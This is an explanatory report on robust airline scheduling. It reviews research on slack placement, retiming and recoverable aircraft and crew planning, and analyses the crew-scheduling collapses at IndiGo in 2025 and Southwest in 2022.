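*Planning for Robust Airline Operations* (Lan, Clarke and Barnhart, 2006) does this in two separate ways. The first changes which aircraft flies which flight without changing the timetable. Suppose one aircraft lands at 10:00 and is often 20 minutes late, and another lands at 10:10 and is nearly always on time. Both need 40 minutes on the ground, and the next flights leave at 10:50 and 11:20. If the unreliable aircraft takes the 10:50 flight, it has 10 minutes of slack and will often leave 10 minutes late. If it takes the 11:20 flight, it has 40 minutes of slack, and the reliable aircraft takes the 10:50 with none. Total slack is 40 minutes either way, but in the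 second arrangement the usual 20-minute delay doesn't make the next flight late.

To compare routes, the planner has to estimate delays on sequences of flights that no aircraft has flown. *New Approaches to Add Robustness into Airline Schedules*, a slide presentation of this work (Barnhart and Clarke, 2002), shows how. The planner follows each aircraft through the historical record and uses the propagation rule to subtract the delay that each flight inherited. This leaves the flight's own new delay, which doesn't depend on the route. The planner can then apply the rule along any proposed route and add up the resulting delays.

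Barnhart and Clarke built their routes from July 2000 records and tested them on August 2000. They counted passengers as disrupted if a flight was cancelled or they had too little time to make a connection. On seven August days with very few cancellations, the new routes reduced the number of disrupted passengers by 159, or 14.8%. The reduction ranged from 3% to 18% across the four small networks. The percentage must have been lower for August as a whole, because cancellations stranded more passengers and the new routes did nothing to prevent cancellations.

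The other approach keeps the routes and moves departure times within a small window, so that fewer passengers miss connections. Barnhart, Clarke and colleagues (2004), in *Airline Scheduling*, describe shifts of about 5 to 10 minutes. Such small changes can matter because a missed connection delays a passenger so much. In one case study they cite, disrupted passengers arrived 419 minutes late on average, and everyone else 14 minutes late. If 100 people change from one flight to another and a small shift lowers the chance of a missed connection from 30% to 20%, ten fewer people face such a long delay. Lan, Clarke and Barnhart found that retiming could substantially reduce missed connections without significantly raising operating costs.

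AhmadBeygi and colleagues (2010) also moved departure times, but to reduce propagated delay. They used data from two days in 2007 at a US airline with more than 500 flights a day. Every aircraft and crew kept its sequence of flights. When a flight moves ten minutes earlier, the gap after it grows by ten minutes and the gap before it shrinks by ten, so the method can only move slack from one connection to another. A computer found the best times in under ten seconds.

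In the least restricted version, most flights could move up to 15 minutes earlier or later. But moving the first flight of a crew's working day earlier or the last one later may put the crew over its legal hours or make it cost more. AhmadBeygi and colleagues therefore tried four limits on moving those flights and simulated each timetable 2,000 times.

| Allowed shift for the first and last flights of a crew's day | Cut in propagated delay, first day | Cut in propagated delay, second day |
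|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| 5 minutes | 24.4% | 25.3% |
| 10 minutes | 38.3% | 39.7% |
| 15 minutes | 48.6% | 50.9% |

AhmadBeygi and colleagues describe the improvement as free, and in the top row it clearly is. But most of the airline's flights are the first or last of some crew's day, and if those are held in place, only about a quarter of all flights can move freely. The schedules in the bottom row may break crew rules, and planners would lose some of the gain by fixing the violations by hand. The realistic figure is between 5% and 50%. An airline could narrow that range by checking how much longer each crew may legally work, and the paper includes a constraint for this.

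The savings in money also vary widely. On the first of the two days, the original timetable produced about 2,700 minutes of propagated delay, or roughly five minutes per flight. The strictest version saves 148 of those minutes and the freest saves 1,307. At the US industry's average direct cost of $65.80 per minute of delay in 2006, the savings are about $10,000 a day for the strictest version and $86,000 for the freest. Both figures are probably too high, because fuel makes up over 40% of that average cost and an aircraft waiting at the gate burns little fuel.

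The simulation drew its delays from the same distributions that AhmadBeygi and colleagues used to choose the times, so it is an easier test than Barnhart and Clarke's. It also left out repairs, cabin crews and connecting passengers. But *Robust flight schedules through slack re-allocation* reports significant improvements from minor adjustments at an international carrier, so the basic result has support from more than one airline.

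A planner may not need to look far ahead to get most of this benefit. AhmadBeygi and colleagues also tried a simpler model that counts only the delay passed to the next flight. In the least constrained version for the first day, it cut propagated delay by 46.8%, compared with 48.6% for the full model. Delays at this airline mostly died out after one connection. On a tighter schedule they would travel further, and the simpler model would presumably do worse.

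### When delays come together

Most of these methods are designed more to estimate how often each flight is late than to account for which flights are late on the same day. That can make their estimate of the average delay wrong, because a small delay leaves some slack unused and a large one exceeds it.

AhmadBeygi and colleagues give an example of three consecutive flights, with 20 minutes of slack after the first and 30 after the second. If only one of the first two flights has a new delay of 30 minutes, the third leaves on time. If both do, the second arrives 40 minutes late and the third leaves 10 minutes late. Suppose each delay occurs on one day in ten. If the delays are independent, they coincide on one day in a hundred, and the third flight leaves 0.1 minutes late on average. If the same storms cause both, the delays always coincide, and the average is one minute.

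Correlation between delays can also reduce the average delay. Suppose a flight waits for an aircraft and for a crew arriving on another flight, and each delays it by 20 minutes on one day in ten. The flight can leave once both have arrived, so two delays on the same day hold it up no longer than one. Its average delay is 3.8 minutes if the two are independent and 2 minutes if they always coincide.

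*Robust Aircraft Routing* (Yan and Kung, 2018) presents a method for choosing routes that accounts for correlations between delays. The method takes a set of plausible combinations of delays, including those where weather or air traffic control holds up many flights at once, and picks the routes with the smallest total propagated delay in the worst combination. It doesn't assume a probability for each delay. Yan and Kung compared it with the leading method based on averages, using both historical and simulated delays.

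In most of Yan and Kung's tests, the method that prepares for the worst case had lower average delay, less variation and lower extremes than its rival, even though such a method would be expected to do worse on an average day. Where it did worse on one of the three measures, it usually gained enough on the other two to compensate. This is probably because the rival method's average was wrong, since it couldn't handle correlation efficiently. Their largest test had only 117 flights, so the result may not hold for a big network. Marla (2010), in *Airline Schedule Planning and Operations*, found that the best robust method depends on the data and on what the airline chooses to measure.

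### How much slack is really there

The propagation rule treats the turn time as a known number. In practice it varies with the type of aircraft, how busy the airport is and whether enough staff and equipment are free. If an aircraft has an hour on the ground and usually needs 40 minutes, the plan shows 20 minutes of slack. If refuelling starts late and the turn takes 55 minutes, the actual slack is five minutes.

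*Robust airline scheduling with turnaround under uncertainty* (Guardo-Martinez, Onggo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 70 papers and found only three that modelled the work on the ground to make aircraft schedules more resilient. Most of the others use a single minimum time for that work. One reason is that airlines often hire ground-handling companies to do it. These companies move their teams between different airlines' aircraft and have the data that the airline's planners would need.

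Guardo-Martinez and colleagues argue that better estimates would let airlines get the same protection from shorter buffers. This seems right, since a planner who doesn't know how long a job takes has to allow for slow days everywhere. According to Baty and Parmentier, Air France's "minimum" turnaround times are closer to medians, so many turnarounds take less time than the minimum and many take more. The actual slack in a connection can therefore be more or less than the schedule shows, and a connection that shows ten minutes may have none on a bad day.

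### What speaks against padding

The most obvious objection to spare time is that an aircraft on the ground earns nothing. Guardo-Martinez and colleagues say that robustness always has a cost, such as lower aircraft use or extra ground staff, and that models should include this cost.

The cost of slack tends to rise in jumps. Suppose an aircraft makes six two-hour flights a day, with five 45-minute turnarounds between them, at an airport that is open for 17 hours. The flights and turnarounds take 15 hours and 45 minutes. The airline can add 15 minutes to every turnaround without losing a flight, and the main costs are gate space and longer days for the crew. If it adds 16 minutes, the last flight no longer fits and the aircraft does a sixth less flying. An average cost per minute of slack would be misleading both below and above the 15-minute limit.

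Some protection against delays is fairly cheap. INFORMS's *Revamped Crew Scheduling Model Cuts Airline Delays by as Much as 30%* (2019) describes a model that distributes slack across crew schedules. It cut extreme delays by as much as 20–30% on average, and the buffers cost the airline less than 5%. That figure covers only crews, so the cost of idle aircraft is additional.

Another complaint, that padding improves punctuality figures without getting anyone there sooner, is true of one kind of padding. Suppose an airline moves a flight's scheduled arrival from 12:00 to 12:10 and changes nothing else. A flight that lands at 12:20 is now 10 minutes late instead of 20, which is within the usual 15-minute limit for an on-time arrival. But the scheduled gap before the next departure has also shrunk by ten minutes. In the propagation rule, the arrival delay and the slack both fall by ten, so their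 difference stays the same and the next flight leaves exactly as late as before. Arikan's *The impact of airline flight schedules on flight delays* therefore treats scheduled flight time as a separate influence on on-time arrival figures.

Padding does help if the airline also schedules the next departure ten minutes later, because the aircraft then has ten more minutes to catch up. So an airline can judge its padding by how late the next flight leaves. The complaint doesn't apply to the studies of Air France and of Lan, Clarke and Barnhart's new routes, because they leave the timetable unchanged. Nor does it apply to AhmadBeygi and colleagues, who move departures but keep each flight's scheduled length the same.

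The last worry is that people will work more slowly if the schedule gives them more time, and so use up the slack. There seems to be little direct evidence for or against this. *Robust Aircraft Maintenance Routing Problem Using a Turn-Around Time Reduction Approach* (Eltoukhy, Wang and colleagues, 2020) offers the closest indirect evidence. It models ground staff who speed up when an aircraft is late and finish in 30% or even 50% less time than normal, which saves 12 or 20 minutes on a 40-minute job. These figures are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, staff already work well below their top speed under normal conditions.

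Working more slowly on quiet days does little harm if the staff can still hurry when an aircraft is late, because only then is the slack needed. But if the ground-handling company sees the longer gap and sends a smaller team, that team may need the full hour every time. The airline would then be paying for a longer gap that no longer absorbs delays.

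## Can a plan be made easier to repair without adding spare time?

A plan can be made easier to repair without adding spare time, up to a point. Of two schedules with the same flights and the same number of spare minutes, one can be much easier to repair, because controllers can only use an aircraft or crew that is in the right place when something goes wrong. Planners can partly control this by making aircraft routes meet, lining up crews who could take over an earlier flight, and building routes from short round trips that are easy to cancel.

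### Aircraft routes that meet twice

*Robust Airline Schedule Planning* (Agbokou, 2004) gives an example of two aircraft that can swap flights. Aircraft A lands at an airport at 08:10 and leaves at 09:04. Aircraft B lands there at 08:20 and leaves at 09:00. In the evening, both are on the ground at a second airport for 45 minutes.

Suppose A has a fault that mechanics can't fix before 10:30. Its next flight has 180 passengers and B's has 70. If the controllers wait, the 180 passengers leave 86 minutes late. If they swap the aircraft, B takes the 180 passengers on time and A takes the other 70, who leave 90 minutes late. The swap cuts the total delay from 15,480 passenger-minutes to 6,300 because it moves the delay to the flight with fewer passengers.

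The evening meeting lets the aircraft swap back if A has made up enough of its delay by then. Without that meeting, each aircraft could end the day where the other should be, and one might miss its maintenance. Agbokou therefore counts a swap as available only if the two routes meet twice between maintenance visits.

Ageeva and Clarke (2000), in *Approaches to Incorporating Robustness into Airline Scheduling*, looked for schedules with many such meetings. Their software finds the cheapest set of aircraft routes, then excludes that exact set and solves the problem again to get a different set at the same cost. After many rounds, a second program picks the set with the most meetings.

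This works because there are many sets to choose from. In *Robust Scheduling*, a slide presentation of the work, Ageeva and Clarke describe the "optimality curve" as "relatively flat", meaning that many routings cost about the same as the cheapest one. They scored each routing by how many of its possible meetings it achieved, counting two aircraft as meeting if they were at the same airport within a set time of each other. With a limit of 60 minutes, the best routing for a network of 26 flights scored 27.0, compared with 15.6 for the baseline. For 37 flights, the scores were 21.0 and 14.4.

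In a network of 22 flights, both scores were zero when the limit was 30 minutes or less, because no two aircraft met closely enough in the timetable for any choice of routes to create a swap. The scores also count only opportunities to swap. Ageeva and Clarke left tests on historical data to future research, so their results don't show how much delay or money the extra swaps would save.

### Crews who can take over an earlier flight

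Crews can swap in a similar way. Suppose a crew is due to fly at 14:00 but lands at 14:15 and needs 45 minutes to change aircraft. Another crew is already at the airport, waiting to fly at 15:00. If controllers swap the two crews' flights, both flights can leave on time without calling in a reserve crew. The swap works only if both crews are qualified to fly both aircraft, stay within their legal hours and can still get home at the end of their trips.

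Shebalov and Klabjan (2006), in *Robust Airline Crew Pairing*, call the second crew a "move-up crew". They keep the timetable and aircraft routes fixed and search for the crew schedule with the most move-up crews, while limiting how much more it costs than the cheapest schedule. They then generate random disruptions and repair each schedule with crew-recovery software, accounting for reserve crews, deadheading and flights left without a crew. The largest schedule had 228 flights.

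The schedules with more move-up crews had lower crew costs once repairs were included. But Shebalov and Klabjan warn that planners must weigh this benefit against the higher planned cost. If the airline spends too much on move-up crews, its total crew cost soon rises again.

Planners can also prevent some crew problems by having crews change aircraft less often. *Uncertainty Feature Optimization for the Airline Scheduling Problem* (Eggenberg and Salani, 2009) describes a study by Yen and Birge in which the software penalized delays caused by crews changing aircraft. The resulting schedules kept crews with the same aircraft as much as possible. This keeps a delay from spreading to other aircraft through the crew, so there is less to repair, but it adds no new repair options.

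### Short cycles and isolated hubs

When controllers cancel a flight, they usually have to cancel others too, because the aircraft won't be where its next flight starts. Suppose an aircraft flies from its hub to Town A and back, then to Town B and back. If the controllers cancel the flight to A, they also cancel the return, and the aircraft is still at the hub for the flight to B. Now suppose it flies from the hub to A, then to B, then to C and back to the hub. If the controllers cancel the first flight, they have to cancel all four unless they find another aircraft.

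Rosenberger, Johnson and Nemhauser (2004), in *A Robust Fleet-Assignment Model with Hub Isolation and Short Cycles*, plan for repair when they choose the type of aircraft for each flight. They favour short cycles, which are short sequences of flights that begin and end at the same airport. They also try to keep disruption at one hub from spreading to another. An aircraft that flies from Chicago to a small airport and on to Dallas can carry a Chicago delay to Dallas, so Rosenberger and colleagues keep down the number of flights on routes that connect different hubs. They call this number "hub connectivity" and prove that lowering it raises the minimum number of short cycles in the schedule.

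Rosenberger and colleagues' method comes in two versions. One minimises cost with a limit on hub connectivity, and the other minimises hub connectivity while keeping cost within a set percentage of the lowest possible. According to Agbokou, they tried both on schedules with 573, 910 and 2,558 flights and simulated 500 days of operations. The new schedules were more punctual than conventional ones and needed fewer aircraft swaps. Schedules that stopped short of the minimum hub connectivity had less than 1% more cancellations than those that reached it, so they suggested that the version that minimises cost might be better in practice.

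The simulator generated ground delays, longer flight times and unplanned maintenance. Closing a hub for several hours would be a better test of hub isolation, since that is when an airline most needs to protect its other hubs.

Glomb, Liers and Rösel point out in *Fleet & Tail Assignment under Uncertainty* (2022) that short cycles work mainly for airlines whose aircraft keep returning to a hub, and less well for airlines that fly directly between many cities. Their own model works for both. If a flight is cancelled, they assume that the aircraft waits at the departure airport until its route next leaves from there, and they add up the cost of every flight it misses in the meantime. The software first finds the cheapest assignment. It then searches for the assignment with the lowest cost of missed flights among those that cost at most a chosen percentage more.

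A second model deals with an aircraft that breaks down for a long time. It chooses aircraft types so that other aircraft of the same type can cover the missing one's most valuable flights. Such swaps are fairly easy because the replacement has the same number of seats and the crew can usually stay. On real schedules from a large German airline, both models found a solution within ten minutes and significantly reduced the cost of later cancellations. Planners had tended to think that protecting against the loss of a whole aircraft was too expensive and too hard to calculate.

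### Planning and repairing in one calculation

Most of these methods look for a feature that should make repairs easier, such as swaps or short cycles. This approach is simple, but more swaps won't help if they are at the wrong airports. The alternative is to simulate repairs while choosing the plan.

*The recoverable robust tail assignment problem* (Froyland, Maher and Wu, 2014) does this for a domestic network with 53 flights, ten aircraft and three main airports. The planner chooses which aircraft flies each flight on a single day. The model includes 102 scenarios. In 12 of them, one of the main airports closes for three or five hours, starting at 06:00 or noon. In the other 90, one aircraft is grounded for one, two or four hours, starting at 06:00, noon or 17:00. Each scenario is weighted by how likely it is. For example, a one-hour grounding of a particular aircraft at a particular time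 of day has a weight of 3.5%, and a five-hour afternoon closure of a particular airport has 0.6%.

The software first assigns the aircraft without considering disruptions. For each scenario, it then finds the cheapest repair, which may delay flights by up to three hours, cancel them or give them to other aircraft. The repair can't change anything before the first disrupted flight, so the software can't avoid a fault before it happens. It uses each repair to estimate how the repair cost would change if other aircraft flew certain flights. It adds these estimates to the planning problem, solves it again and repeats the process until the estimates closely match the repair costs.

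The method minimises the weighted average cost of repairs, as two-stage stochastic programming does. It also adds a penalty for each flight that moves to a different aircraft, which discourages changes without limiting them. Despite the paper's title, the method has no recovery budget.

Froyland and colleagues compared their plans with those from a rule by Grönkvist that gives each connection a penalty based on its length. The rule treats two hours between flights as ideal. It heavily penalises gaps of roughly three to five hours because, like the medium-length gaps at SWISS, they waste aircraft time but are too short for the aircraft to stand in for another. Froyland's team used the same software to find the best repairs for both sets of plans, so the skill of the controllers did not affect the comparison.

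The size of the gain depended on two costs that are hard to know. The swap penalty represents the trouble of moving a flight to another aircraft. The loss rate is the share of the fare that the airline loses for each passenger on a cancelled flight whom it doesn't rebook, and it can exceed 1 if the airline also loses future bookings. The table gives the reduction in average recovery cost for loss rates from 0.25 to 3, calculated from the results in the preprint.

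| Swap penalty (Australian dollars) | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.9% | 0.7–1.3% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 9.2–14.8% |
| 2,500 | 10.3% | 1.2–13.3% |
| 5,000 | 4.0% | 1.4–6.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 0.9–1.7% |

The largest reduction was 14.83%, at a penalty of $1,000. The preprint's table lists this result under a loss rate of 0.25, but its text gives the loss rate as 1, for which the table shows a reduction of 12.83%. Froyland and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.77%, which covers only the table's three middle rows and excludes the two lowest loss rates. Including the other two rows and those loss rates lowers the average to about 4.6%.

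The gains are largest in the middle of the table, probably because that is where the plan affects what controllers do. The shortest delay in the model is 30 minutes and costs $2,250. Under either plan, controllers will swap freely if a swap costs much less than that and mostly delay flights if it costs much more. In between, a good plan can save them from an expensive choice. The saving came mainly from fewer swaps at a penalty of $1,000 and mainly from less delay at $2,500.

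Froyland and colleagues say that these gains don't increase planning costs. Since airlines mostly look for any workable set of routes, choosing the one that is easiest to repair takes only computing time, up to about three hours in these tests. But the ten aircraft in the model are interchangeable. In a fleet like SWISS's, where some aircraft burn less fuel than others, moving a flight to a different aircraft would often change the fuel bill.

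The study has other limits, some of which Froyland and colleagues report. The new plan made little difference in the largest disruptions. Most of the relative improvement came from scenarios with a single faulty aircraft, and when an airport closed, the repair cost depended mainly on how many flights the closure affected. In some scenarios, the new plan did worse than the old one.

The baseline was also fairly easy to beat. Froyland and colleagues tried four other rules for the cost of a connection, and one that used the square root of the connection's length did better than Grönkvist's rule in 47 of 54 cases. It lowered the average recovery cost by 5.7%, compared with 4.6% for the full method, although the two averages cover slightly different sets of cases. A simple rule could match the full method because the full method was still partly minimising Grönkvist's connection costs. The full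 method can start from any rule, so it would presumably have done better with the square root. Still, a good rule of thumb may provide much of the benefit.

Froyland and colleagues also tried to minimise the cost of the most expensive repair instead of the average repair cost. This took about four times as long and lowered the maximum by only about 1%, which suggests that the most expensive days were expensive under almost any plan.

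Finally, they tested the plans on the same 102 scenarios they had used to build them, so the gain would probably be smaller with new disruptions. The model covers one day and leaves out crews and maintenance. *Stochastic Tail Assignment under Recovery* (Xu, Wandelt and Sun, 2019) extends the approach to schedules of four to seven days and adds a penalty for aircraft that miss a planned maintenance visit. A swap that saves an afternoon's flights can leave an aircraft far from its hangar when its inspection is due.

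### Rules of thumb that survive a test

Eggenberg and Salani choose departure times that improve some simple feature of the schedule, while limiting how much the airline may lose compared with the best schedule on paper. They then disrupt the schedule and repair it with a full recovery algorithm. Planning this way requires no forecast of disruptions and is about as hard to compute as ordinary scheduling.

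Eggenberg and Salani tested this on public data from a European airline. The retimed schedules absorbed more delay without further changes. When a disruption was too severe to absorb, the recovery algorithm left fewer passengers disrupted, and compensation costs were lower. The same small timing changes therefore improved both robustness and recoverability, which Eggenberg and Salani measure separately.

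Their main argument for simple features is that complicated models often produce schedules with these features anyway. Such schedules tend to have more idle time, shorter routes, more places where aircraft cross or more possible crew swaps, which experienced planners also look for. Some evidence comes from real operations too. Eggenberg and Salani cite a study of 11 KLM schedules from 2002, in which the number of aircraft on the ground correlated significantly with punctuality. But an aircraft on the ground provides both slack and a chance to swap, and the study doesn't show which of them helped.

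Froyland and colleagues object that nobody can know in advance whether a feature will help, and that a feature that works on one network may fail on another. Their own results partly support this objection. The square-root rule did well, but two of the other simple rules did slightly worse than Grönkvist's on average, and the formulas don't make it obvious which would do best. A planner can use a simple rule to find candidate plans, but should simulate repairs before trusting the rule.

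### When recoverability is nearly free

A planner can make a plan easier to repair at little extra cost when many plans have almost the same nominal cost but differ in how easy they are to repair. Airline schedules often have such near-ties. Suppose five identical aircraft land at a hub between 09:00 and 09:30, and five flights leave between 10:30 and 11:00. Any aircraft can take any flight, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to match them. All 120 operate the same flights and have the same total time on the ground, which is the sum of the departure times minus the sum of the arrival times. If this repeats in the afternoon, there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 plans for the day.

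Software that minimises only nominal cost chooses arbitrarily among these plans. Only some of them bring two aircraft together again in the evening, which makes a plan easier to repair. The airline can get one of those at no extra nominal cost by setting the software to break ties in favour of easy repairs.

To go further, the airline has to pay. Let c* be the cost of the cheapest plan. The planner can search for the plan with the lowest expected recovery cost among those that satisfy

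nominal cost ≤ (1 + δ) × c*.

With δ = 0, the planner chooses only among exact ties. A larger δ admits more plans, and the airline should raise it only as long as each increase saves more on repairs than it adds to the nominal cost. In an invented example, the costs per day might look like this:

| Plan | Nominal cost | Expected recovery cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary cheapest plan | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $1,100,000 |
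| Best of the ties (δ = 0) | $1,000,000 | $88,000 | $1,088,000 |
| Best plan with δ = 1% | $1,010,000 | $70,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Best plan with δ = 2% | $1,020,000 | $66,000 | $1,086,000 |

The first $12,000 of savings costs nothing. The next $18,000 costs $10,000, which is worthwhile, but the last $4,000 also costs $10,000, so the airline should stop at 1%. Shebalov and Klabjan warn of the same turning point in crew schedules.

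Near-ties are scarcer when the planner's choices affect sales or pay. Froyland and colleagues mention Smith and Johnson's "station purity" method, which limits the number of aircraft types that serve each airport. This makes swaps easier, but the airline may then have to send a large aircraft to a town that could fill only a small one. Hub isolation has a similar drawback because it also restricts which aircraft types fly where. Move-up crews can raise the planned crew cost. Even in tail assignment, differences in fuel use turn many ties into small gaps, though a small δ will often cover them.

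Rearranging a schedule also can't add aircraft or crews. A swap helps when one aircraft breaks down and another is free. When a storm closes an airport and delays most of the fleet, there may be no free aircraft or crew, which is probably why Froyland and colleagues found so little benefit in those scenarios. To recover from a day like that at an acceptable cost, an airline probably needs reserve aircraft and crews, which it has to pay for even on days when nothing goes wrong.

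## What do the collapses at IndiGo and Southwest show?

In December 2025 India's largest airline, IndiGo, ran out of pilots who could legally fly its schedule and cancelled more than 2,500 flights in three days. Three years earlier, Southwest Airlines in the United States cancelled nearly 17,000 flights around Christmas, although its pilots' union says it had enough crews. IndiGo had too little slack, while Southwest apparently had slack that it could not find or assign in time.

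### IndiGo runs out of pilots

IndiGo carries almost two-thirds of India's domestic passengers. In March 2024 India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), issued stricter limits on pilots' working hours, according to The New Indian. The limits took effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. The second phase restricted duties between midnight and 5 am, so an airline needed more pilots to operate the same night flights. Naidu, the civil aviation minister, told Parliament in his *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* that IndiGo had promised full compliance and confirmed that it was ready for its winter schedule.

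The strain on IndiGo showed in November, when its cancellation rate rose from 0.48% to 1.57% and the share of its flights that ran on time fell from 84.1% to 69%, according to The Morung Express' *India's domestic air traffic rises 7pc in Nov despite IndiGo-related disruptions*. Bad weather also contributed to the delays.

From 3 to 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed another 1,852. News On AIR's *DGCA imposes over Rs 22 crore fine on IndiGo Airlines* (2026) reports that over 300,000 passengers were stranded, and The Wire reports a later government figure of 364,933. On 5 December the airline operated only 706 flights and, according to Connor's *IndiGo cancellations snarl India's air travel for fourth day* (2025), cancelled every departure from New Delhi.

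The DGCA announced the findings of its inquiry on 17 January 2026, blaming "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the new rules, deficient software and weak management. Joy's *DGCA slaps Rs 22.20 crore fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* reports that the regulator said the crew rosters kept pilots on duty for as long as possible, relied more heavily on deadheading and aircraft swaps, and left "minimal recovery margins". Controllers normally use deadheading and aircraft swaps to repair a disrupted schedule, but IndiGo was already relying on them to run its ordinary schedule, so it had fewer available when disruptions occurred.

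The DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees, about $2.5 million. Of this, 18 million was for six violations, including inadequate buffers in the rosters. The rest was a daily fine for failing to comply fully with the new limits for 68 days, up to 10 February 2026. The total fine is about 3% of the 7.5 billion rupees that IndiGo had refunded to passengers by 9 December.

IndiGo also had to pledge a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the DGCA releases in stages as it certifies reforms to leadership, crew planning, software and board oversight. Sharma (2026) reports in *IndiGo flight disruptions* that the DGCA cautioned the chief executive, Pieter Elbers, and had the head of the operations control centre relieved of operational duties. Elbers has since left, according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026).

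These findings are hard to check. Patel (2025) noted in *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December* that the inquiry's full report is confidential. The DGCA also had an interest in blaming the airline, because it was responsible for overseeing the rule change. According to The Wire, a parliamentary committee found the answers of both the DGCA and IndiGo "evasive and unconvincing". The ministry ordered an internal inquiry at the DGCA.

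### Thin buffers or poor preparation?

The DGCA had issued the revised rules about 20 months before the second phase began, so IndiGo knew they were coming. IndiGo told the DGCA that the disruption "arose primarily from misjudgement and planning gaps" and that it had needed more crew than it expected, according to Live From Lounge's *IndiGo wins time till February 2026 to fix its act*. By that account, the schedule failed because its planners underestimated how many crew it required. With a correct estimate, they could have hired more pilots or sold fewer flights.

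Buffers matter even if this is the whole explanation, because slack also absorbs planning mistakes. Suppose an airline expects to need 4,100 pilots under new rules but actually needs 4,200. A 3% buffer would give it 4,223, which is just enough. But if it needs 4,400, the buffer is too small and only better preparation would have helped.

The timing suggests that thin buffers made the shortage worse. If the shortage had only left some flights without pilots, IndiGo would have cancelled a similar share of its flights every day. But it cancelled 1.57% of its flights in November, when the new limits were already in force, and on 5 December it flew less than 40% as many flights as it did three days later. Such a sudden drop looks like disruption spreading from one crew to the next. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because the shortage may also have grown during November as pilots used up their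 permitted hours.

Other Indian airlines had to follow the same rules and did not collapse. Government figures in DT Next's *Domestic airlines cancelled 6,890 flights affecting over 9.66 lakh passengers in Dec* show how many flights each airline cancelled in December, including those cancelled for bad weather. The third column compares cancellations with each airline's share of domestic passengers in January 2026, as reported by The Wire. On-time figures for December come from The Week's *Domestic air traffic rises to 16.69 crore in 2025* (2026).

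| Airline | Flights cancelled | Cancelled per percentage point of market share | Flights on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiGo | 5,689 | 89 | 62.7% |
| Air India Group | 924 | 35 | 66.3% |
| SpiceJet | 79 | 20 | 46.9% |
| Akasa Air | 39 | 8 | 55.6% |

For its size, IndiGo cancelled about two and a half times as many flights as Air India Group and eleven times as many as Akasa, so the new limits alone can't explain the collapse. SpiceJet and Akasa were late more often than IndiGo, but they rarely cancelled.

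The comparison doesn't show why the other airlines did better. They may have had more spare crews, prepared earlier or had fewer night flights. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* reports that SpiceJet ran 100 extra flights for IndiGo's stranded passengers, so it must have had some spare capacity. An investigator would need data on each airline's crew reserves and night flights from before November to tell these explanations apart.

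### A quick recovery with outside help

IndiGo was back to more than 1,800 flights a day by 8 December, a turnaround that the DGCA called "swift". But the DGCA had made the recovery much easier by suspending two of the night-duty limits for IndiGo until 10 February. The airline could then use pilots in ways that the rules had just prohibited, an exemption that no scheduler could have arranged. On 9 December the DGCA also ordered IndiGo to cut its domestic winter schedule by 10%, as ch-aviation reported.

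IndiGo presumably did not plan for 2,507 cancellations and the suspension of a safety rule, so the speed of its recovery is weak evidence of how recoverable the original schedule was.

IndiGo has since added some slack. Its crew buffer, meaning pilots beyond the minimum needed for the schedule, rose from zero in December to 3% in February, according to The Federal. Mathrubhumi reports that pilot crews per aircraft rose from fewer than six to about seven. Much of that increase probably came from flying less, because IndiGo took on only 100 trainee first officers in January, far too few to account for it.

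Pilot numbers also grew more slowly than before. Business Today's *Inside IndiGo's FY26 hiring gap* (2026) reports that the airline added 18,000 flights but just 330 pilots in the financial year. These totals overstate the problem, because the extra flights come to about 50 a day, or less than 3% of a schedule of some 1,860 daily flights, while the extra pilots are about 7% of the 4,640 Airbus pilots that IndiGo reported having available for February. However, each pilot can do less flying under the new limits.

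The new buffer has not yet been tested under the full rules. Sam reports in *DGCA Extends Pilot Rest Rule Deadline To March 2027* that in October 2026 the DGCA postponed full implementation for a third time, to 31 March 2027. Airlines had complained about costs and the number of crew they would need.

### Southwest loses track of its crews

Southwest's collapse began with a winter storm that reached Denver on 21 December 2022 and shut down much of Chicago Midway the next day. These were the airline's two largest stations, and a quarter of its flight crews started their trips there. Southwest's chief operating officer told a US Senate committee that the airline cancelled nearly all its flights at each airport for about a day and a half (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). Crews usually work for three days at a time, so if a crew can't leave Denver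 on Thursday, the flights it was due to work from other cities on Friday and Saturday also lack a crew.

The pilots' union put the total at 16,700 cancelled flights and about two million stranded passengers. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, testimony from the same hearing, union president Murray (2023) blamed the way Southwest repaired its schedule. A program called Baker rearranged aircraft and passengers with little regard for crews. Another program, SkySolver, reassigned the crews, and its solutions could contradict Baker's. In the later KLM experiment, similar damage occurred when the aircraft schedule was repaired near-optimally and crews were dealt with afterwards.

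Murray describes how the repairs fell behind. On 22 December, schedulers had already planned the next day's crews around the delays when a wave of late cancellations forced them to start again. By 24 December they were refusing inquiries from dispatchers. The scheduling systems assigned crew members wrongly or lost track of them, so staff had to trace people by hand. This added more calls to phone lines that were already jammed, and crews waited hours to get through.

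During Southwest's collapse, between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, or roughly 10% to 25% of the pilots the union represents. Some were on flights that needed a pilot, but schedulers couldn't reassign them. Southwest also flew 517 empty aircraft to reposition planes and crews, often on routes where it had just cancelled passenger flights. According to Murray, almost all the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer assigned when Southwest cancelled them.

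Watterson put more of the blame on the weather and poor winter preparation. Extreme cold affected jet bridges and ground vehicles, de-icing equipment was a bottleneck, and Southwest "did not have enough winter operational resilience". He said the crew software never stopped working. Changes came in faster than schedulers could enter them, so the crew records went out of date, and the software couldn't reassign crews without current records.

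The union and Southwest both had something to gain from their version of events. The union negotiates with Southwest over pay and working conditions, and its account clears the pilots and blames management. Southwest was facing angry customers and a federal investigation, so it benefited from presenting the storm as exceptional.

They do agree that the control centre's records fell behind and that available crews went unused, but they disagree about whether Southwest should have seen it coming. The union has the better evidence that it should have, because a storm in October 2021 had already caused a similar crew-scheduling failure, with over 2,200 cancellations. According to Murray, other airlines used SkySolver during the 2022 storm without trouble, so the fault probably lay in how Southwest used it.

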